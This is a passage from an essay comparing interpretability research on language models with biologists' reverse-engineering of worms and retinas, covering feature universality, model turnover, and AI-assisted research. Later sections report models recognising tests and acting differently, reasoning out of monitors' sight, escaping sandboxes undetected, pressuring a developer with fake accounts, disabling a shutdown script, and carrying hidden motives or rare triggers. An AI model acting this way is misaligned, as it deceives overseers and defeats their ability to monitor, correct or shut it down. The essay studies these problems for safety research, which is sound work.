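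In *C. elegans*, a neuron called FLP senses touch on the head and signals to a neuron that makes the worm back away. In the worm *Pristionchus*, FLP's fiber is too short to reach that neuron and connects to one that promotes forward movement. This may be why *Pristionchus* keeps attacking when it bumps into prey. The pain-sensing neuron ASH also takes a different route through the *Pristionchus* brain and has different neighbors, but it makes both worms avoid the source of pain. Someone who assumed that *Pristionchus* was wired like *C. elegans* would probably be wrong about FLP's effect but right about ASH's, though partly for the wrong reasons.

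The same circuit can be wired differently even in two mammals. In 2016, Huayu Ding and colleagues reported that starburst cells, which supply the inhibition in the retina's direction-selective circuit, connect to one another differently in mice and rabbits. They suggested that the difference compensates for eye size, because a moving object's image crosses a mouse's smaller retina more slowly. Biologists can use conservation to form good hypotheses about a new species, but they still have to test them.

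### Similarity without ancestors

If two networks started from different random weights and ended up alike, the cause must be something they shared, such as their data, task, architecture or training method. The closest biological parallel is convergent evolution. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their common ancestor had nothing so complex. Similar solutions can still differ in their details. An octopus, unlike a person, has no blind spot, because its nerve fibers leave from the back of the retina.

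In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that separately trained networks learn similar features and circuits. They had found curve detectors, built from similar circuits, in the early layers of several image networks, but they called the general claim speculative. In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared these shared parts to the similar anatomies of animals. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could eventually compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new model.

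*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites representations shared across models as evidence that a theory of training is emerging. If such a theory could predict features from the data and the task, researchers would know what to look for before they examined a new model. For now, they have to compare networks to find out which features they share.

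### Training the same network again

The mildest test of universality is to retrain a network from different random starting weights. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, did this for seven mathematical tasks, using two architectures and four training runs for each. In one task, the network was given two of the 120 possible shuffles of five objects and had to find the single shuffle with the same result as doing one after the other.

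They concluded that every network used the same algorithm. It represents each shuffle $a$ as a grid of numbers, or matrix, $\rho(a)$. It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, which gives $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$, and then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The trigonometric method for clock arithmetic is a special case.

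But several sets of matrices work, and in 50 further runs on the five-object task, networks did not always use the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality. A researcher who has explained one such network knows roughly what to expect in the next, but still has to find out which matrices it uses.

Researchers can also disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and described a different algorithm from Chughtai's. With clock arithmetic, the opposite happened. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that two slightly different kinds of transformer had learned different methods, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. Both represent numbers as angles. The Clock adds the two angles, while the Pizza treats them as arrows and adds those:

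$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha + \sin\beta) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The combined arrow points along the line halfway between the two angles, but it shrinks as the angles move apart and vanishes when they are opposite.

This became a well-known counterexample to universality. Two and a half years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined whole groups of neurons instead of single ones, including groups in Zhong's networks. They found the Pizza's pattern in the Clock network too, and concluded that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. If researchers can misjudge whether such tiny networks share an algorithm, we should be cautious about similar conclusions for language models.

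### Matching neurons and matching features

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five versions of GPT-2 with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations over 100 million tokens correlated most strongly with its own. With so many candidates, some will match fairly well by chance, so they also measured how well the neuron matched random mixtures of neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the average correlation of its best real matches exceeded that of its best mixtures by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 would qualify.

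Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed, or about 1.3 percent, compared with about 4.2 percent in the small version. Most of the neurons that passed were easy to interpret, such as one that fires just after a comma and another that fires in medical text.

These percentages are low for networks that differ only in their starting weights, but two networks can share a feature without having a matching neuron. Suppose one network represents Texas by the activations (1, 0) and California by (0, 1), while another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). No single neuron matches, but rotating the first network's activations by 53 degrees gives the second's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found this kind of match between training runs of small transformers. It predicts that activation-based tools, such as steering vectors, will carry over better than findings about particular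 weights if researchers correct for the rotation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) also reported that the features it extracted were "largely universal between different models".

So even if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, researchers may have to read them again in every model. One network might have a neuron for rivers in general, while another has one for the Rhine.

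### The same map, different routes

Two networks can represent information in similar ways but use different algorithms to process it. Much of the best-known evidence for universality is only about how networks represent information.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image models and found that the ones that solved more tasks were more alike. Better language models also resembled image models more closely. They measured this resemblance with captioned pictures, by checking how much a picture's nearest neighbors in the image model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbors in the language model. They suggested that models converge because fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and because a larger model is more likely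 to be able to learn the best one.

Some of this convergence may be an artifact of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when the models have nothing in common. They compared 204 pairs of image and language models, then shuffled the captions to see how much similarity arose by chance. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between language ability and CKA, a measure of how similar the overall arrangements are, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and the overlap in neighbors stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the models became more similar in which things they placed close together, but not clearly in their overall arrangement.

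Other researchers have questioned that conclusion. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) joined all the inputs into a tree using the shortest possible links, and found that models converge on this larger structure too. But Shi, Han and colleagues found in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that about 88 percent of the links that models shared merely joined an input to its nearest neighbor. They also showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements converge.

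Training seems to produce some shared structure. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reported an average universality score of 0.196 for 162 trained image models, compared with about 0.03 for random noise or raw pixels. Untrained networks scored significantly lower than trained ones.

None of this shows that networks use their representations in the same way. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the layer where a simple probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Similarity between the models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so they seemed to represent the problems in similar ways but compute the answers differently. However, in a separate comparison, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained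 ones scored 0.612, so a score like 0.875 is poor evidence that models have learned the same things.

Studies of circuits also give mixed results. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two code models had circuits for the same concepts, but in different layers and with different ways of building up the result. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four model sizes. The heads consistently appeared after about two billion tokens of training, but their positions varied more than their timing. Researchers who want to reuse a finding should therefore expect to locate the circuit or head again in each new network.

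### Models with a common ancestor

Some networks do have ancestors. In fine-tuning, developers take a trained base model and train it further, for example to follow instructions. The new model starts with all the base model's weights, much as a species starts with its ancestor's genes.

In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared how Llama 7B and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is in which box. All four models used mostly the same circuit. Versions with extra training in arithmetic did better because the training had improved one step of that circuit. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

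But fine-tuning can also add things that the original model lacked. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden motive by training it further, and no explanation of the original model could have included that motive. Explanations inherited from the original model may therefore be least complete about the kind of change that developers worry about most.

Shao and colleagues tried to transfer circuits from a Llama model with one billion weights to one with three billion. They trained a table that uses the importance of each part of the small model to predict the importance of each part of the large one. On tasks the table had not been trained on, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the large model and 0.25 for random predictions. As in the 2025 circuit-finding competition, a higher score doesn't mean a more accurate circuit.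 Meta made both models by trimming Llama 3.1 8B and training the results further, so their shared origin may have helped. The method did worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse on Qwen-2.5 models. It also predicts only which parts matter, not what they do.

### How much has to survive

Suppose researchers make $F$ findings about each generation of models, and a share $s$ of everything they know still holds for the next generation. After $n$ generations, the number of findings that apply to the current model is

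$$K_n = F\,(1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{n-1}) = F\,\frac{1-s^n}{1-s}$$

With 100 new findings per generation, this gives:

| Share that survives | Findings after 10 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 111 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 651 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 956 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

Suppose a safety check needs 500 findings about the current model. At this pace, researchers would reach 500 in the seventh generation if 90 percent of findings carry over from each generation of models to the next, but would never reach it if only 50 percent do. At 50 percent, they would need to make more than 250 findings per generation.

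Biologists are close to the bottom row, because a worm today is practically the same as a worm in 1986. AI companies, however, replace their models within months, and nobody knows which row describes interpretability. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training, but this doesn't show whether they survive from one model to its successor.

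Old findings can save time even if many of them don't carry over. Suppose it takes ten hours to explain a circuit from scratch and one hour to check whether an old explanation fits. If half of old explanations fit, checking first takes six hours on average. If only 5 percent fit, it takes 10.5 hours, so researchers would do better to start from scratch.

To measure the survival rate, researchers could choose 200 findings about an existing model at random, since the famous ones may be unusually universal. For each finding, they would write down what changing the relevant part should do. When the next model came out, they could search it for the corresponding part but not revise the prediction. They should run the same test on a fine-tuned version, a copy trained from new random weights, and another company's model, to see how much ancestry, data and architecture each contribute. They should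 also test a network with random weights as a control.

Researchers would also need to repeat the test on the original model with differently worded tasks, because some findings don't hold even within one model when the wording changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task within single models. Each circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 of those pairs.

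If 90 percent of findings carried over from each generation of models to the next, researchers could eventually know about ten times as much about the current model as they could learn from studying it alone. If fewer than half carried over, they would always know less than twice as much, and would have to rely on explaining each new model faster.

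## Ways in which neural networks are harder to study than organisms

Neural networks are harder to study than organisms in at least five ways, listed here from the one that probably adds the least time to the one that could add the most. Networks have no fixed anatomy, and they can recognize tests. Developers replace them so quickly that researchers may have to start again before they finish, a problem biologists never had with the worm. Networks can also do an enormous range of things, and researchers are expected to rule out even rare behavior. Nobody has measured these delays, so the ranking is a judgment. Researchers have at least a partial remedy for each.

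### Parts without a fixed place or purpose

Every *C. elegans* has the neuron AFD, so a biologist who reads an old paper about it can find the same cell in a worm today. Animals also have recognizable cell types, so once researchers knew what one starburst cell does, they knew roughly what to expect from the others. In a language model, most neurons follow the same formula and differ only in their weights, and retraining can move a function to another part of the network.

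Biologists can also narrow down their hypotheses by asking what a part is for. A worm has to find food, avoid poisons and reproduce, so a neuron that ends at the tip of its nose probably senses something that matters for one of these. Developers know exactly what goal a network was trained on, but this rarely helps, because neurons for chemistry, French grammar or baseball scores could all help a model predict the next word.

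This disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because every part of a trained network has a fixed location and all copies of the network are identical. A program can also search a new network for parts that behave like those in an old one. Biologists can't always rely on evolutionary purpose as a guide either, since they still disagree about how much human DNA has a function.

Researchers can also study how a part of a network forms, because developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from various points in training. Researchers can restart training from a checkpoint, leave out some of the data, and see whether a circuit still appears. Biologists can rarely do this, but Richard Lenski and colleagues came close. Since 1988 they have grown twelve populations of *E. coli* and frozen samples every 500 generations. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability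 to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When the researchers thawed older samples and let them evolve again, only bacteria from about generation 20,000 or later gained the ability, so an earlier mutation had probably made it more likely to evolve.

Replaying a leading model's training would be expensive, and usually only the developer has the checkpoints, although the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models. Even without a replay, finding the right parts again probably adds only weeks or months per model.

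### Models that recognize tests

Language models can increasingly guess what an experiment is for, which a worm cannot do. Human volunteers often can, so psychologists sometimes hide the purpose of a study. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

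Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2 percent of them, and its developers will think it is 25 times safer than it is. Mythos 5.2 is probably not this extreme, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it.

Anthropic tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43 percent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent and Opus 5 in 32 percent. cheema objects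 that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did, so readers cannot tell how far to trust the rest of the audit.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing the test.

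Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

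Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which may be less of a problem for interpretability than for other methods. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, argues that a more capable model can act better during a test but is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about the test. Researchers could look for those thoughts, or suppress them as they did with Sonnet 4.5. Still, people usually need examples of lies to build a lie detector, and if every example comes from a test that the model recognized, the detector may detect role-play instead of lying.

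### Reasoning that models do not write down

AISI also measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already noticed in September that Astra reasons less in visible text.

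OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigated what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models that predict text better before further training, and models with certain changes in architecture, can reason more without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures, but expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

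Models can also hide what they do. AISI switched off Mythos 5.2's safeguards and told it to try to escape from the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that a model is not supposed to leave. A monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The model refused in 64 percent of runs, but 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, which is about 16 percent of all runs. Fewer than 15 percent of earlier models' attempts succeeded undetected. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties relevant to monitoring are weakening faster than they expected.

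Models can write down their reasoning, which gives researchers an advantage they never had with worms. If models stopped doing this, researchers would lose that advantage rather than face a new disadvantage, but their work would still take longer. Nanda's team explained why Gemini disabled a shutdown script largely by reading what the model had written, and tracing the same decision through its activations would have taken much longer. If written reasoning became useless before researchers had good replacements, their work could plausibly take several more years.

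### Models that keep changing

A neural network can be superseded in less time than it takes to publish a study of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* dates the announcement of the first Mythos model to April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented Mythos 5.1 as the company's most capable model on September 1, and by November 11 Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing its successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.1 therefore held its position for about ten weeks at most, whereas Lindsey and colleagues published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's circuits five months after that model came out. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* quotes a prediction by Anthropic's Logan Graham that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models.

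But researchers can still learn from an old model, even if nobody uses it any more. Thirteen months after the release of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described another experiment on the model, which examined how it withholds information. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set. When the researchers added a phrase suggesting that the user wanted to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They found that features for harm and refusal together stopped the model from attending to the right answer. Turning down a single refusal feature restored the accuracy to 93 percent.

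Tools can also stay useful for longer than the models they were first used to study. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version of the method that Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons contribute, and the researchers published their code and a demonstration on an open model. Others can refit the tool to a different model without having to reinvent it.

Old models are less useful for studying behavior that only new ones have, such as recognizing tests reliably. Outsiders can also lose access when a company withdraws a model whose weights it never published. Frequent new releases add almost no time for a researcher who wants to understand any one capable network, but they add months per generation for one who has to explain the newest model, and that work never ends if too few findings carry over. This is a problem only because each model takes so long to explain,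 since researchers who could explain a model in a week could easily keep up with a new one every ten weeks.

### A much wider range of behavior

The worm has 302 neurons, and its 1986 wiring diagram contains about 7,600 connections, including those to muscles. Qwen3.6-27B, the open model in Anthropic's demonstration, has about 27 billion weights, which is 3.6 million times the number of connections in the worm's diagram. If the time needed for reverse engineering grew in proportion to these counts, and the worm took 40 years, the model would take more than 140 million years.

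That number isn't credible, because counting parts is a poor way to measure difficulty. Researchers have explained the main algorithm of the clock-arithmetic network, which has 226,000 weights, but they still cannot fully explain the worm. A weight is a single number, while a worm's synapse has a strength, a sign and a timing that can all change with the animal's state. Large networks may also repeat similar mechanisms many times.

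The range of behavior is probably a better guide. Worms crawl, feed, lay eggs, mate, and learn a little about where to find food. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), current AI systems can use tools, browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents, and developers use them to speed up AI research. They can do most of this in many languages and on almost any subject.

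The work needed to explain a network's skills depends on how many mechanisms those skills share. Suppose a model has 100,000 skills and each takes one person a month to explain. Explaining them all would take about 8,300 years of work. If the skills are all combinations of 1,000 shared mechanisms, which also take a month each, explaining the mechanisms would take 83 years. Spending another hour on how each skill combines them would add about 50 years, for a total of roughly 130. The numbers of skills and mechanisms are invented, but sharing could matter more than the size of the network.

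A complete explanation of a neural network would have to cover its whole range of behavior, which could easily add decades to the work. Researchers do not need to explain everything, however. A developer worried about deception can usually ignore how the model writes recipes.

### Behavior that almost never happens

Biologists are usually satisfied with explaining what an organism typically does. Haspel and colleagues, for example, don't require proof that no worm will ever behave unusually. People who rely on an AI model may need that kind of assurance, because one rare failure could be very harmful and every copy of the model has the same flaw.

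Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains a trigger, which occurs in a share $p$ of inputs. A tester needs $1/p$ random inputs, on average, to meet it once. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a trigger appears in one of every million inputs, about three million random tests give a 95% chance of finding it, and running that many is feasible. But if the trigger is one particular sequence of three word pieces from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ possible sequences. A processor that tried 100 random ones per second would need about 660,000 years, on average, to find it. Testers can do much better by guessing what kind of trigger to look for, but they could still miss one that nobody has thought of.

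A search for rare behavior in a neural network can involve hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. A different behavior that occurred randomly in one of every billion transcripts would have a 62 percent chance of not appearing in those 481 million at all.

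Researchers did not link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, until around 1980, about a decade after Vane explained how the drug works. His explanation covered the drug's usual effects, so it had not led anyone to expect this one. An interpretability researcher could likewise explain nearly everything a model does and overlook the part that matters once in a billion times.

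Researchers who look inside a model could, in principle, find a dangerous mechanism without seeing the input that triggers it. But to rule one out, they would have to know that they had not missed anything, and today's methods leave out much of what happens even on a single prompt. A more modest approach is to monitor the model's activations all the time. This can work without knowledge of the trigger if the monitor can detect the harmful behavior as it begins. Developers might also accept evidence that a failure is extremely rare, much as regulators approve drugs without proof that they never cause harm. If people insist on a guarantee for every possible input, there is no obvious limit to how long the work could take.

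### Networks designed to be easier to read

Biologists mostly have to study organisms as they are, but developers can change how they build networks. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes two responses to overlapping features. Researchers can try to separate the features after training or design architectures that discourage overlap.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried a version of the second approach by training small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with similar abilities. Few companies would use that much computing power for their main product, though they might for a small model that monitors others.

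Developers could also try to preserve written reasoning, for instance by avoiding architectures that let a model reason at length without it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether such architectures will become dominant. The paper describes training models to be easier to oversee as an early-stage idea that could become central to oversight.

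Simplifying a system does not guarantee that people will understand it, as JCVI's researchers found with their minimal cell. A network with few connections may be easier to explain, but researchers still have to work out the explanation. Designers have the best chance of saving time if they make networks easy to understand from the start and test whether researchers can understand each new model faster.

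## Adjusting the timescales for experiments and researchers

Interpretability could move much faster than biology did, even if AI companies never build networks that are easier to read. Biologists took 48 years to find the wiring for direction selectivity, but that is calendar time. It doesn't account for how many people were working on the problem each year, and it includes decades of waiting for better microscopes. Before applying a figure like this to neural networks, we need to know how much work it represents and how much time faster experiments would have saved.

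### How much work went in

A researcher-year is one person working full time for a year. Reliable head counts are hard to find for either field, so the ranges here are guesses based on a few known numbers.

More than a thousand laboratories study *C. elegans* today, but many of them study aging or development rather than behavior, and there were far fewer laboratories in 1986. If there were 300 to 500 laboratories on average, with five researchers each, and 10 to 30 percent of their work was about how neurons produce behavior, then that work took between 6,000 and 30,000 researcher-years over forty years.

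Interpretability is a much smaller field. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the research fellowship places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort, across all of AI safety. If an average of 50 to 300 people have worked full time on mechanistic interpretability since 2020, they have put in roughly 300 to 1,800 researcher-years. Worm biologists would then have done 3 to 100 times as much work.

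Suppose explaining a language model takes as much work as biologists have put into the worm's behavior so far. A field of 300 people would need 20 to 100 years, and one of 3,000 would need 2 to 10. The larger field would probably save less time than this, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. But researchers could do plenty of the work in parallel. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) says that alignment research has far more exciting directions than people to work on them.

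### How many experiments, and how informative

The number of experiments a researcher can run in a year varies even more than the number of researchers:

| Experiment | Rough number per year |
|---|---|
| Killing a neuron in a worm by hand, at five worms a day | 1,000 |
| Stimulating and recording from worms on one automated setup | 50,000 |
| Training a small language model in a new way and testing it, with one AI agent | 5,500 |
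| Silencing one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B for one short prompt, on one processor | 3 billion |

The first figure assumes 200 working days. The second is an estimate from Haspel, Boyden and colleagues' *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) for a proposed machine that would run continuously. The third is based on the pace of the AI agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Experiments on neural networks are therefore between about 5 times and 3 million times faster than operating on worms by hand.

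Most of those three billion experiments would reveal very little. We can measure how much a researcher learns from a yes-or-no experiment in bits. If the answer will be "yes" with probability $p$, the experiment provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. An experiment that could equally well go either way provides one bit. If silencing a neuron has only a 1 percent chance of changing the model's answer, the experiment provides about 0.08 bits, so a researcher would need about 12 of them to learn as much as from one well-chosen experiment.

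We can now put the three quantities together. If a problem requires $Q$ bits of information, and $N$ researchers each run $e$ experiments a year that provide $g$ bits on average, the time needed is

$$T = \frac{Q}{N\,e\,g}$$

For example, 50 researchers who each run 20 experiments a year and learn half a bit from each experiment would need 20 years to collect 10,000 bits. If each could run 20,000 experiments a year, they would apparently need only a week.

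That can't be right, because each person would have to plan and interpret about 80 experiments every working day. The formula also assumes that the correct explanation is among the possibilities the researchers are testing. Monod spent years measuring β-galactosidase without taking the right explanation seriously, and more measurements of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

### What faster experiments cannot shorten

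Suppose that a share $s$ of the original time went on steps that faster experiments do not shorten, such as thinking of the right hypothesis, and that everything else now goes $k$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. For a problem that originally took 48 years, it gives:

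| Share that experiments cannot shorten | $k$ = 10 | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.4 years | 24.0 years | 24.0 years |
| 20% | 13.4 years | 9.6 years | 9.6 years |
| 2% | 5.7 years | 1.0 year | 1.0 year |

With these illustrative inputs, the answer depends mostly on $s$. Once experiments are 1,000 times faster, making them another 1,000 times faster saves almost no time, but reducing $s$ from 20 to 2 percent cuts the total from almost ten years to one.

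Nobody has measured $s$ for the biological cases, though their histories allow rough guesses. With $k$ at 1,000, the part that experiments can shorten takes less than a month in each case, so almost all of what remains is the part they cannot:

| Case | Original time | Time left | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how the worm's head neurons respond (1963–2024) | 61 years | 1–11 years | A year of modeling, and up to ten years when few neuroscientists were interested |
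| Finding the retina's wiring for direction selectivity (1963–2011) | 48 years | 2–12 years | Two years of ideas, and up to ten years of sorting out conflicting evidence |
| The lac operon model (1940–1960) | 20 years | 7–17 years | Monod's mistaken hypothesis, counted either from the easy enzyme test or from the first growth curves |
| The genetic code (1953–1966) | 13 years | Up to 8 years | Theories that came before the experiment with U's |

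Before the adjustment, the worm took more than four times as long as the genetic code. Afterwards the ranges largely overlap, and the lac operon, which historians remember as a quick success, could well be the slowest of the four. The retina's 48 years are a poor forecast for interpretability because most of that time was spent waiting for instruments, a wait that interpretability researchers do not face. Even so, fast experiments may not reduce every such problem to a few months, because researchers could still make a mistake like Monod's.

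Interpretability researchers may already have made such a mistake. Cammarata and Olah found their famous example of superposition in 2019, and Cammarata now says that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. If that account is right, researchers relied for about seven years on a misreading that they had the data and tools to check, which is a long time in a field where a simple experiment takes a fraction of a second.

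### What AI researchers could speed up

AI could reduce $s$ by doing some of the thinking as well as running the experiments. In the 48-year example with $s$ at 20 percent, 9.6 years remain. If AI did half of the remaining work ten times faster and people still had to do the other half, the total would fall to about 5.3 years.

Chen and colleagues tested AI agents on ten problems with language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

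In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, and did so on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. On deception, for example, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve the results.

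The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Even if all the methods were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. But the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on larger models, so luck cannot explain all of the agents' result.

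In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project that took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. At these prices, a modest budget could pay for the equivalent of many extra researchers.

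If these agents used their full 48 hours, each attempt took about 1.6 hours, of which training took 30 minutes. Even instant training would therefore have let them try only about 45 percent more methods. They were fast mainly because they could also read, write code and choose the next attempt without waiting for a person.

They could do this because someone had already built good tests for the problems. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no test, and that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each attempt takes a week instead of 1.6 hours, the same 150 attempts would take five agents 30 weeks.

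### Choosing a question and choosing an experiment

AI systems seem to be better at planning experiments than at deciding what to study. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models fixed research problems from AI development. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37).

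This is close to the $g$ in the earlier formula, the information gained per experiment. Sherburn found that the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration. The models seem to be improving faster at reaching a given result efficiently than at reaching better results.

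*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between research projects. It showed them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Random guessing would usually get between 37 and 55 pairs right, and Fable 5 got about 55. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

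With so few pairs, it is hard to tell whether any model is better than another. One commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the human judges had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had done very little thinking. Both might do better with more time. The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. In 1955, for example, most experts might have preferred a proposal to derive the genetic code by theory.

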